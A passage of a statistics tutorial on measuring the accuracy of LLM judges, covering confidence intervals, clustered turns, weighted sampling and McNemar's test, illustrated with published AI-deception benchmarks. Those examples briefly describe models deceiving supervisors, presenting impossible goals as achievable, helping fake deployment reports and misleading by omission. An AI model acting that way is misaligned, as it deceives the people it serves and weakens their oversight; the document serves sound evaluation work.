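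Many programs instead use the Wald interval, the textbook formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approach for fewer than a few hundred data points. Its examples include a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

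In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulates many small validation sets to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true value. With a true recall of 0.95, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 positive cases and 40% of the time with 10. The main cause is that a judge with a recall of 0.95 finds all 20 cases in 36% of samples, and the Wald interval then shrinks to a single point at 1.0. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 0.84 to 1.0. Anglin slightly prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's, but considers both reasonable.

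The same paper is also useful for choosing a sample size. An evaluator needs 78 positive cases to estimate a recall of about 0.70 to within 10 percentage points, and 320 to estimate it to within 5 points. If 2% of turns are positive, that requires roughly 3,900 turns for the wider margin and 16,000 for the narrower one.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

The two judges' intervals for slip recall overlap between 0.48 and 0.57, but overlap is a poor test of whether the difference could easily be chance. If two estimates come from separate sets of turns and have the same standard error, *s*, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92*s* apart. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of √2 × *s*, so a gap of 2.77*s* is enough to rule out zero at the 95% level.

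The separate intervals also don't account for A and B having labelled the same 20 slips. If B found all 7 slips that A found, then B alone is right on 7 slips and A alone on none. If their hits overlap on only one slip, the minimum possible, B alone is right on 13 and A alone on 6. The first case is much stronger evidence for B, but the intervals are the same in both. The section "Testing two judges on the same turns" shows how to compare judges using these discordant turns, where only one judge is right.

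### Intervals for F1

F1 mixes two shares with different denominators, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, get round this with a related score:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F* is the share of turns that both the judge and the reference called slips, among those that at least one of them called slips. For A it is 7/23, with a Wilson interval of 0.156 to 0.509. Because F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*), converting both ends gives an F1 interval of 0.27 to 0.67. In Lam and colleagues' simulations, this method came closer to the nominal coverage than the Wald interval did.

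The bootstrap is more general and also works for macro-F1. The evaluator draws 1,000 turns at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the test, so some turns appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator calculates F1 on this resample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores. This method is called the percentile bootstrap. The number of slips typically varies between 12 and 29 across resamples, and this variation is part of the uncertainty.

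Goutte and Gaussier developed a Bayesian method, which the Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for credible.bayesian.utils* (2023) implements. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the test, and updates it with the counts. For precision and recall, the result is a beta distribution. For F1, the program repeatedly draws two random numbers from gamma distributions:

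*U* from a gamma distribution with shape TP + λ and scale 2

*V* from a gamma distribution with shape FP + FN + 2λ and scale 1

F1 = *U* / (*U* + *V*)

The number λ sets the prior, and the documentation recommends 0.5 for anyone unsure. For A's slips, the shape parameters are 7.5 and 17. The middle 95% of the draws forms a credible interval, which contains the true F1 with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right.

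| Method | A: F1 of 0.47 | B: F1 of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval for F*, converted | 0.27–0.67 | 0.40–0.71 |
| Percentile bootstrap (approximate) | 0.21–0.67 | 0.38–0.71 |
| Bayesian, λ = 0.5 | 0.25–0.66 | 0.39–0.71 |

The methods agree closely here, and all of them give an interval at least 0.3 wide. The bootstrap becomes unreliable with fewer positives. Suppose a test contains three slips and the judge finds all three without a false alarm. Every resample that contains a slip has an F1 of 1.0, because resampling cannot produce a kind of error that the original sample lacks, so the bootstrap interval is 1.0 to 1.0. The Bayesian interval for the same counts is 0.52 to 1.0, which is a far more sensible summary of three turns. About 5% of the resamples would contain no slip, leaving recall undefined. Anglin's simulations exclude such resamples.

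Anglin also tested the bootstrap for F1 at a prevalence of 10%. With 30 to 100 texts (about 3 to 10 positives), the nominal 95% interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, and it often fell short with 100 to 300 texts too. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four groups (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost all conditions. Adding more imaginary items can reduce coverage. In a similar test on simple proportions, adding two successes and two failures sometimes pulled the interval so far towards 0.5 that it missed a high true value most of the time.

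### Turns in the same conversation

All the intervals so far assume that turns are independent. But turns from one interrogation share a suspect, a crime and a style of lying. A judge that misunderstands the premise may get several of them wrong, so ten turns from one interrogation usually provide less information about the judge's accuracy than one turn from each of ten interrogations.

The design effect measures this loss:

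design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of turns per conversation, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between conversations rather than within them. If ρ is 0, the turns are independent. If ρ is 1, the judge gets either every turn in a conversation right or every turn wrong, so each conversation counts as one turn.

With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 turns count as about 526 independent turns. The interval becomes √1.9, or about 1.38, times as wide, which increases the margin for A's accuracy of 91.2% from about 1.8 percentage points to 2.4. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and an evaluator should estimate ρ from the results.

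Even a modest ρ can greatly increase the uncertainty in a score when conversations are long. Anglin simulated up to 50 people who each produced about 30 texts, with ρ at about 0.11 and a true score of 0.90. An interval that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Labeling more conversations is therefore better than labeling longer ones. With 400 relevant texts and ρ at 0.1, Anglin's margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for groups of 10 texts and 9.3 points for groups of 50.

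For slip recall, *m* is the number of slips per conversation, not the number of turns. If the 20 slips come from 20 different conversations, the design effect is 1 and the interval of 0.18 to 0.57 needs no adjustment. If they come from four conversations with five slips each, the design effect is 1.4 at the same ρ, and the 20 slips are worth about 14 independent ones. Grouping often widens the interval less for rare labels than for common ones, unless a few scripts supply most of the examples.

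For F1 and other scores whose confidence intervals have no simple formula, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole interrogations. Each resample draws 100 interrogations with replacement from the original 100 and keeps all ten turns of each. A hierarchical version also resamples the turns within each drawn interrogation, which usually gives a wider interval.

Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap when each person has about three texts and the hierarchical bootstrap when each has about 30. Both recommendations include adding an imaginary person who has one text in each of the four groups. Interrogations of ten turns fall between these two settings. Most conversations contribute at most one slip, so the cluster bootstrap fits slips better.

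### Checking flagged turns more heavily

Because slips are rare, experts who label a random sample waste most of their time on truthful turns. An evaluator can instead build an enriched sample, which contains a larger share of the rare label than the full collection, usually by checking many of the turns that the judge has flagged. This works well if the evaluator corrects for the oversampling afterwards.

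Suppose a judge flags 3,000 of 100,000 turns as slips. Experts check 300 random flagged turns and find 140 slips, then check 300 random unflagged turns and find one. In this sample, the judge caught 140 of 141 slips, so its recall seems to be 0.99.

That figure is badly wrong, because the two groups are so different in size. Each flagged turn that the experts checked stands for 10 turns, but each unflagged one stands for 97,000/300, or about 323. The weighted estimate is

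slips found = 140 × 10 = 1,400

slips missed = 1 × 323 = 323

recall = 1,400 / (1,400 + 323) = 0.81

The share of slips needs this correction, which lowers it from 23.5% in the checked sample to a weighted estimate of 1.7% for the full collection. Precision concerns only the flagged turns, so 140/300 is a fair estimate of it without the correction.

Even the weighted recall is very uncertain, because everything the evaluator knows about missed slips comes from one turn.

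| Slips among the 300 unflagged turns | Estimated slips missed | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 323 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 647 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

One more slip in the sample of 300 unflagged turns would have lowered the estimated recall from 0.81 to 0.68. The Wilson interval for 1 out of 300 is 0.06% to 1.86%, or about 57 to 1,808 missed slips. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.96, and this range still treats the count of 1,400 found slips as exact.

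Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studies uncertainty in recall estimates for document searches in lawsuits and patents. Small samples tend to overestimate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 0.25, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 0.31. About 5% of these samples include no relevant unretrieved documents and so give a recall estimate of 1.0, an error much larger than any possible underestimate. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have a perverse incentive to check fewer unretrieved documents, which can make the search look better.

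For the interval, Webber recommends simulating plausible totals for each group from its sample and calculating recall from each pair of totals. This accounts for the uncertainty in both groups and for their finite sizes.

More expert time should go to the unflagged turns, but the evaluator doesn't have to sample them all at the same rate. Webber suggests dividing a group into strata, which helps when some strata contain more of what the evaluator is looking for. The judge's other labels can define these strata. In the constructed example, slips make up 5.6% of A's "lie" labels but only 0.5% of its "truthful" labels, so an expert checking "lie" turns would find missed slips about eleven times as fast. The evaluator still has to check some "truthful" turns and weight every stratum by its size, or the estimate would miss the slips that A labeled "truthful".

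### The rule of three

A judge may have missed slips even if a random sample of its unflagged turns contains none. If a share *p* of the unflagged turns are slips, the chance of finding none in *n* random turns is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so an evaluator who finds no slips in *n* turns can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*, a bound known as the rule of three.

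For 300 unflagged turns, the limit is 1%, so up to 970 of the 97,000 turns could be slips. Recall could then be as low as 1,400/2,370, or 0.59, although the point estimate is 1.00. To support a claim that recall is at least 0.90, the experts would have to check nearly 1,900 unflagged turns and find no slips.

The rule applies to any zero cell in a confusion matrix. Neither A nor B called any of the 20 slips an unsupported fact, so the rule gives an upper limit of 15% for this error for each judge. The exact limit is 14%, because the rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples. At MagicSchool, an evaluator that caught all 12 of its severe test cases could still miss up to 22% of such faults, and one that caught all 79 could miss up to about 4%.

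### LH-Deception: 16 judgments from one trajectory

Published validations often report agreement on a small sample without an uncertainty interval. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI agent that works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a supervisor, which is also a language model. GPT-5, acting as an auditor, then reads the whole history and marks each round as deceptive or not, with a type and a severity score. The share of rounds it marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324.

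To check the auditor, a human expert spent three hours on one complete run of 16 rounds and agreed with 15 of the 16 judgments. The Wilson interval for 15/16 is 0.72 to 0.99, so agreement could be excellent or rather ordinary. Even this interval is too narrow, because all 16 rounds come from the same run. If the within-run correlation ρ were 0.1, they would count as about six independent rounds. Estimating ρ requires comparing runs, so a single run is not enough.

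Agreement on 15 of 16 rounds does not establish precision or recall either. In the one disagreement, the agent proposed a threshold for a metric, and the auditor marked this as falsification because the threshold was not in the source file. The expert saw nothing deceptive in it. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 rounds the auditor marked as deceptive. Its precision in this run would be 3/4 if it marked four rounds and 12/13 if it marked thirteen.

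Xu and colleagues then had three experts label 155 rounds from 10 randomly chosen runs in a larger check. Cohen's kappa between the auditor and the annotators was 0.732. If about half of these rounds were deceptive, the auditor and annotators agreed on roughly 87% of them. The confidence interval for that agreement would be about 80% to 91% if the rounds were independent. With an average of 15.5 rounds per run and a within-run correlation ρ of 0.1, the 155 rounds are equivalent to about 63 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 76% to 93%.

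This second check gives reasonable support to the broad result, because a gap of 58 percentage points between two models is much larger than these error rates would readily explain, unless the errors depended strongly on which model wrote the text. The evidence for differences between models with similar rates is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 25% is only about three points above Claude Sonnet 4's, and the standard errors are 4.5 and 3.3 points. Xu and colleagues calculate these standard errors across 20 whole runs per model, which correctly accounts for the grouping of rounds.

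The experts labelled only whether a round was deceptive. They did not check the type labels behind the paper's finding that falsification is the main type of deception, ahead of concealment and equivocation.

### Fifty utterances and one dominant label

Milkowski and Weninger (2026) checked labels for types of deception in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us* with agents based on Llama 3.2, and Google's Gemini classified what the agents said in meetings. Gemini labelled 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify.

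Gemini, ChatGPT and two human coders each labelled the same random sample of 50 utterances. The humans agreed with each other on 73%, and Gemini agreed with the humans on 86%. If the 50 utterances are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% figure is 74% to 93%.

The larger problem is that the sample provides almost no information about Gemini's recall on falsification or concealment, because it probably contains very few examples of either. At the rates Gemini assigned these labels, 50 deceptive utterances would include about one falsification, and there is a 70% chance that they would include no concealment. If some of the 50 were not deceptive, the expected number of each would be even lower. Two raters who assigned labels at random in Gemini's proportions would agree on 84% of utterances, so 86% agreement is not impressive by itself.

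Milkowski and Weninger also ran the classifier three times on the full dataset, and 87.2% of utterances received the same label each time. This shows that Gemini is consistent, but a judge can consistently mistake vague lies for equivocation, and repeated runs do not add human labels to check it against.

The main finding, that equivocation is by far the most common type of deception, is still fairly safe. Even if every disagreement with the humans were a falsification that Gemini had labelled as equivocation, equivocation would make up about 77% of deceptive utterances, or 65% at the pessimistic end of the interval. The claim that agents rarely lie outright is weaker, because on the same assumptions falsifications could make up 16% or even 28% of deceptive utterances instead of 2.2%. Judge errors may also explain part of the contrast with the Minecraft games, where Ahn and colleagues found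 very little equivocation, although the models, rules and categories differ too.

The small sample is more informative for the same paper's second classification task. Gemini labelled 98% of all utterances as directives, meaning attempts to get others to act, so it would label about 49 of a random sample of 50 that way. But it agreed with the human coders on only 72% of the sample, so a typical coder must have disagreed with about 13 of those 49 labels. If the sample is representative, people would call roughly three quarters of the utterances directives, rather than nearly all. Fifty examples are enough to detect an error this large in a common label.

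Coders can check the rare types of deception by sampling utterances by Gemini's label, but the results then need to be weighted by how common each label is. Suppose the coders check 50 utterances from each type, confirm 40 of the 50 falsifications, and decide that 2 of the 50 equivocations are really falsifications. Without weights, Gemini's recall on falsification seems to be 40/42, or 0.95. But equivocation is about 41 times as common as falsification in Gemini's output. Correctly labelled falsifications would make up 2.2% × 0.80, or 1.8%, of deceptive utterances, and those mislabelled as equivocations would make up 91.2% × 0.04, or 3.6%. Weighted recall would be about 0.33, and falsification would be more than twice as common as in Gemini's labels.

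## Testing two judges on the same turns

In the constructed example, judge A agrees with the reference labels on 912 of the 1,000 turns and judge B on 899. These totals don't show how often the judges were right on the same turns, so testing whether the 13-turn gap could be due to chance requires comparing the judges turn by turn.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 864 | 48 | 912 |
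| A wrong | 35 | 53 | 88 |
| Total | 899 | 101 | 1,000 |

Turns that are hard for judge A tend to be hard for judge B. The judges are wrong on the same 53 turns, but if their errors were unrelated, they would share only about 9.

A test for independent samples ignores this overlap. It assumes that A and B labelled different sets of 1,000 turns, so either judge might have drawn the harder set. Under that assumption, the gap of 1.3 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.31 points and a p-value of 0.32. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the judges were equally accurate. Because both judges labelled the same turns, neither could have drawn a harder set, and the standard error of the gap is only 0.91 points.

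### Why a discordant turn is like a coin toss

The judges are both right or both wrong on 917 turns, which therefore do not favour either judge. On the other 83, the discordant turns, only one judge is right, A on 48 and B on 35. If the judges are equally accurate in the population that the turns come from, a discordant turn is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. We can therefore test for a difference by checking whether 48 heads in 83 tosses would be surprising.

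A fair coin gives 41.5 heads on average in 83 tosses, with a variance of 83/4, or 20.75. The observed count is 6.5 above the average, and 6.5² / 20.75 is 2.04. With *b* for the turns that only A gets right and *c* for those that only B gets right, the same calculation simplifies to

chi-square = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (48 − 35)² / 83 = 2.04.

This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the coin is fair and there are enough tosses, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A value of 2.04 or more then occurs about 15% of the time, so p is about 0.15. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not show that A is more accurate.

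The judges may still differ in accuracy. The standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of turns. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, so B could be slightly better than A, or A could be better by about three points.

### Exact and mid-p versions

The chi-square distribution is an approximation that becomes poor when there are few discordant turns. The exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. On the 20 designed slips, A alone is right once and B alone is right eight times. Nine tosses of a fair coin have 512 equally likely outcomes, of which 10 give eight or nine heads, so the probability of a split at least this uneven in B's favour is 10/512. Doubling it to cover equally uneven splits in A's favour gives an exact p of 0.039.

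The exact test is conservative because so few p-values are possible. With eight discordant turns, a split of 8 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.008, and the next possible split, 7 to 1, gives 0.070. An evaluator who uses a threshold of 0.05 therefore declares a difference only at 8 to 0. When the judges are equally accurate, that happens less than 1% of the time, well below the 5% that the threshold allows.

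The mid-p version reduces this caution by counting the observed split at half its probability in each direction. For the slips, this subtracts 9/512 from the exact p and gives 0.021. However, the error rate can exceed 5% for some numbers of discordant turns. With eight, a 7 to 1 split is also significant under mid-p, so the test finds a difference 7% of the time when the judges are equal. With nine, it does so 3.9% of the time.

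In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated each version's error rates and power (the chance of detecting a real difference). They concluded that the mid-p and ordinary chi-square versions are both better than the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small to moderate samples.

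*Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares systems that assign topics to papers, uses the chi-square test when there are 20 or more discordant cases and the mid-p test when there are fewer. The same rule is reasonable for comparing judges. However, the printed mid-p formula subtracts only half as much as it should, which would give 0.030 for the slips instead of 0.021. The exact test is still the right choice for anyone who needs a guarantee that the error rate stays below 5%.

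NCSS's statistical software manual *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)* gives a continuity-corrected version as (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). It approximates the exact test and is similarly conservative. For all 1,000 turns, both tests give p = 0.19, while mid-p gives 0.16.

An evaluator should choose the version of the test before seeing the results, because even in a large test the choice can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard, where two models differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054.

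### At least six discordant turns

The strongest possible result is that every discordant turn favours the same judge. With *m* discordant turns, the exact p is then 2 × 0.5^*m*, so no result can be more significant than this:

| Discordant turns, all for one judge | Exact p | Mid-p | Chi-square p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

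The exact two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant turns, and the mid-p value can't with fewer than five. The chi-square p-value can fall below 0.05 with only four, but this is a fault of the approximation, since four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 1/8.

This limit matters for rare labels. If the constructed example had contained 10 slips instead of 20, and the judges had disagreed at the same rate, about four or five turns would have been discordant. The exact test probably could not have shown a difference in recall, and the evaluator could have known this before calculating anything.

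### The same test within each label

Recall is the share of right answers within one row of the confusion matrix, so McNemar's test on a single row compares the two judges' recall for that label.

| Reference label | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 737 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Lie | 107 | 12 | 5 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.096 |
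| Designed slip | 6 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Unsupported fact | 14 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| All turns | 864 | 48 | 35 | 53 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

A has the higher recall on truthful turns, and B has the higher recall on slips and unsupported facts. For lies, the evidence is too weak to say which judge has the higher recall. The test on all turns misses these differences because they favor different judges. The discordant turns split 45 to 13 for A on truthful turns and lies together, and 22 to 3 for B on the two rare labels. Either split would be very unlikely if the judges were equally good on those turns, but the combined split is 48 to 35 for A, which would not be unusual if the judges were equally good overall.

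The overall result also depends on the mixture of labels. Slips and unsupported facts make up 6% of the constructed turns. If they made up about 10%, and each judge's recall stayed the same, A and B would be equally accurate. The overall test is useful to someone who will use the judge on dialogue with the same mixture and regards every error as equally bad. Anyone else could wrongly conclude from an overall p of 0.15 that the judges are interchangeable.

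The overlap between the judges matters as much within a label as overall. With the same two recalls on slips, the discordant turns could have split anywhere from 7–0 (exact p = 0.016) to 13–6 (p = 0.17). The two recalls alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so evaluators should report the two discordant counts alongside the recalls.

A p-value does not show the size of the difference. NCSS's manual describes several intervals for a paired difference, including Robert Newcombe's, which combines the two judges' Wilson intervals and adjusts for the correlation between their results. For slips, Newcombe's interval for B's advantage in recall runs from 6 to 56 percentage points, so the advantage could be small or very large.

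The p-values in the table also don't account for the number of labels tested or for turns that come from the same interrogation. "Testing precision, F1 and several labels at once" covers both issues.

### How many turns a paired test needs

Kotawala studies how large a benchmark has to be before a paired test can reliably detect a given gap. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, the required number of turns is

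*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

where *d* is the share of turns that are discordant and δ is the gap in accuracy. (Kotawala writes the formula with the two accuracies and their correlation, which is equivalent.) The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power.

In the constructed example, *d* is 0.083 and δ is 0.013, so *N* is about 3,850. If the true gap is 1.3 points, the evaluator would need nearly four times as many turns to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

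Pairing still helps, because a comparison on separate sets of turns would need about 2.1 times as many turns for each judge. Across 40 pairs of models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found a median ratio of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The ratio is higher when the two models tend to get the same questions right.

Many published rankings are based on too few questions. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has at least *N* questions, the number needed for a gap of that size. Of the 40 pairs of models, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 percentage points or less. Every pair more than 5 points apart was resolved. Among the top ten models on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were unresolved despite its 12,032 questions.

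"Unresolved" is a stricter verdict than "not significant", because a gap must reach 2.8 standard errors to count as resolved but only 1.96 to count as significant. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the verdict adds no information to the p-value. The verdict is also uncertain when the true gap is small, because *N* depends on the square of the gap, which is then hard to estimate precisely. The formula is more useful for planning a test, when the evaluator can decide in advance which gap would matter.

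For a rare label, *N* counts only the turns with that label. If the judges continue to disagree on 45% of slips, as A and B do, the requirements are:

| True difference in slip recall | Slips needed | Turns needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 21 | 1,050 |
| 20 points | 81 | 4,050 |
| 10 points | 346 | 17,300 |

The first row is too optimistic because it relies on a normal approximation. With 20 slips, the formula gives a power of about 78% for a difference of 35 points. Direct calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives about 58% for the exact test and 70% for mid-p. Getting an exact p of 0.039 in the constructed example therefore took some luck, even if B's advantage is as large as it looks.

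The approximation is much better for larger tests. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, designed for 80% power, the chi-square and mid-p versions had a median power of 79%, and the exact and continuity-corrected versions had 76%. On three real pairs of models, samples of size *N* detected the difference 79.6% to 82.7% of the time.

Kotawala also warns against taking a sample size from an ordinary calculator and then reducing it to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct paired sample is 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that three common tools return 736 per group, which this shortcut reduces to 515. However, two independent groups would need about 1,470 questions each at these accuracies, so 736 is too few for either design. Whatever the source of that number, calculating *N* directly from the expected discordant share avoids the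 problem.

### Choosing among three judges on 100 responses

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models deceive people during software projects. In "active" scenarios, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof that a program has no defects, and a response counts as deceptive if the model recognises that the goal is impossible but presents it as achievable. In "passive" scenarios, the user openly asks for help with a deception, such as a false deployment report, and a response counts as deceptive if it helps.

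To choose a judge for this benchmark, the researchers compared three models' labels with human labels on 100 responses. Two researchers labelled each response independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Judge | Active, of 50 | Passive, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 46 | 48 | 94 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46 | 43 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 | 46 | 88 |

Liu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2.6 because it agreed with the human labels most often. They do not report a paired test of the judges, and the totals are not enough to calculate one. But the totals do limit the possible results. Kimi-K2.6 made 6 errors and GLM-5.2 made 11. If GLM-5.2 made all of Kimi-K2.6's errors and five more, the discordant responses split 5 to 0. If they had no errors in common, the split is 11 to 6. The same reasoning gives a range for each pair:

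| Pair | Most overlap in errors | Exact p | Least overlap in errors | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 11 to 6 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 12 to 6 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 3 | 1.00 | 12 to 11 | 1.00 |

Kimi-K2.6 cannot be significantly better than GLM-5.2 on the exact test, however their errors overlap. It is significantly better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro only if DeepSeek-V4-Pro also misjudged every turn that Kimi-K2.6 misjudged. If Kimi-K2.6 alone misjudged one turn, the turns that only one of the two judges got wrong would split 7 to 1, and p would rise to 0.070.

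The other two judges nearly tied overall, but each did better on one type of scenario, as in the constructed example. GLM-5.2 did better on active scenarios by four responses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on passive ones by three. Neither difference could be significant with samples of 50.

Kimi-K2.6 was still a sensible choice, because the researchers had to use some judge and the one with the highest score is the best guess if cost is no concern. But the 100 responses do not establish that Kimi-K2.6 is the most accurate of the three. By Kotawala's formula, detecting a true gap of five points between Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2 would take about 150 to 530 responses, depending on how much their errors overlap. Kimi-K2.6's 94% agreement is also likely to be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same responses to select the judge and to report its agreement.

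### Two prompts and 81 disagreements

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two judges is more accurate can avoid most of the labelling, because only the turns on which the judges disagree need a reference label. When both judges give a turn the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the turn cannot be discordant. In the constructed example, the judges disagree on at least the 83 discordant turns and at most 136 turns, since they may have given different wrong labels to any of the 53 turns that both got wrong.

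Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used this shortcut in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* to compare two prompts for the same judge, GPT-4o. They trained models using a lie detector that flags suspicious responses for closer checking, then used the judge to measure how often the trained models deceived. The old prompt comes from Cundy and Gleave's earlier study and has two labels, truthful and deceptive. The new one adds "ambiguous" and explicitly counts omitting important details as deception.

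The researchers applied both prompts to 200 responses from each of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original model, a reference version after an initial round of fine-tuning, and the final version after reinforcement learning. The prompts produced different labels for 81 of the 600 responses. One annotator then labelled those 81 responses in shuffled order, without seeing which version wrote them or how the judge had labelled them.

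| Version of the model | Disagreements | Only new prompt right | Only old prompt right | Neither right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Reference | 21 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Final | 33 | 28 | 5 | 0 | 0.00007 |
| All | 81 | 55 | 24 | 2 | 0.0006 |

The paper does not report these p-values, but they can be calculated from its counts. Overall, the annotator sided with the new prompt 55 times and with the old one 24 times, which is strong evidence for the new prompt. The new prompt agreed better with the annotator on all three versions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the final version. On the other two versions combined, the annotator sided with the new prompt 27 times and with the old one 19 times (exact p = 0.30).

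Part of the new prompt's lead also comes from its extra label, "ambiguous", which the old prompt did not include. The annotator gave this label to seven of the disputed responses from the original model. Both prompts were wrong in only two cases, so the new prompt must have been right on at least five of the seven. Without those seven, the new prompt would have at most 10 correct labels, and the old prompt would still have 10.

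For the final version, the new prompt missed fewer deceptive responses than the old one but mislabelled more truthful ones. It labelled 148 of the 200 responses deceptive, and the old prompt labelled 115. That difference of 33 equals the number of disagreements, so in every disagreement the new prompt's label was "deceptive" and the old prompt's was "truthful". The annotator found 28 of these responses deceptive and 5 truthful. The new prompt therefore caught 28 deceptive responses that the old one missed, which gives it higher recall on that label, and mislabelled 5 truthful responses that the old one got right. With only five discordant responses, the difference on truthful responses cannot be significant on the exact test.

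Many of the 28 responses mislead by omission. In one, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the model replies that all is going smoothly without mentioning that a prized vase is probably a counterfeit. One of the five responses is about a dangerous delivery route. It warns of an "extremely high risk" of militant checkpoints but does not give the exact figure of 35%, and the annotator decided that it disclosed the danger.

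### What labelling only the disagreements leaves out

Human labels for the 81 disagreements are enough to measure the difference in accuracy between the two prompts, but not the accuracy of either one. Both prompts gave the same label to each of the other 519 responses, and nobody checked those labels. If all 519 are correct, the new prompt is right on 95.7% of responses and the old one on 90.5%. If a fifth of them are wrong, the figures are about 78% and 73%. The difference is 5.2 percentage points in both cases.

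Recall and precision also depend on the unchecked responses. Recall on deceptive responses requires the number that both prompts missed, and precision requires the number of truthful responses that both prompts called deceptive. An evaluator can still test whether two judges have the same recall for a label, because that test uses only the turns with that label on which the judges disagree. For the constructed slips, labelling only the disagreements would give the 8 to 1 split and its exact p of 0.039, but not the recalls of 70% and 35%.

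The shortcut also depends on how the evaluator chooses the cases. The annotator labelled all 81 disagreements, so the counts need no weighting. A random sample of the disagreements would also allow a fair test, though a weaker one. A sample chosen by the judges' labels could mislead. If the annotator had checked only the responses labelled deceptive under the new prompt alone, the result would have measured the precision of those extra labels and missed any response correctly labelled deceptive under the old prompt alone.

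To estimate the new prompt's accuracy, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a separate random sample of 50 responses from the DolusChat dataset. GPT-4o with this prompt agreed with a human on 86% of them, with a 95% interval of 76% to 94%. Cundy and Gleave had reported 91% agreement for their judge, which used the old prompt. These two figures don't show that the old prompt is more accurate, because they come from different samples and 91% is within the interval. The paired comparison on the same responses, which favours the new prompt, is the better guide to the prompts' relative accuracy on the models' own responses.

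### Whether two judges use the labels equally often

The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether two judges use each label equally often on the same turns. It is easy to confuse with McNemar's test of accuracy, but it doesn't use the reference labels. Differences in how often the judges use each label matter when a study reports a judge's label totals as rates.

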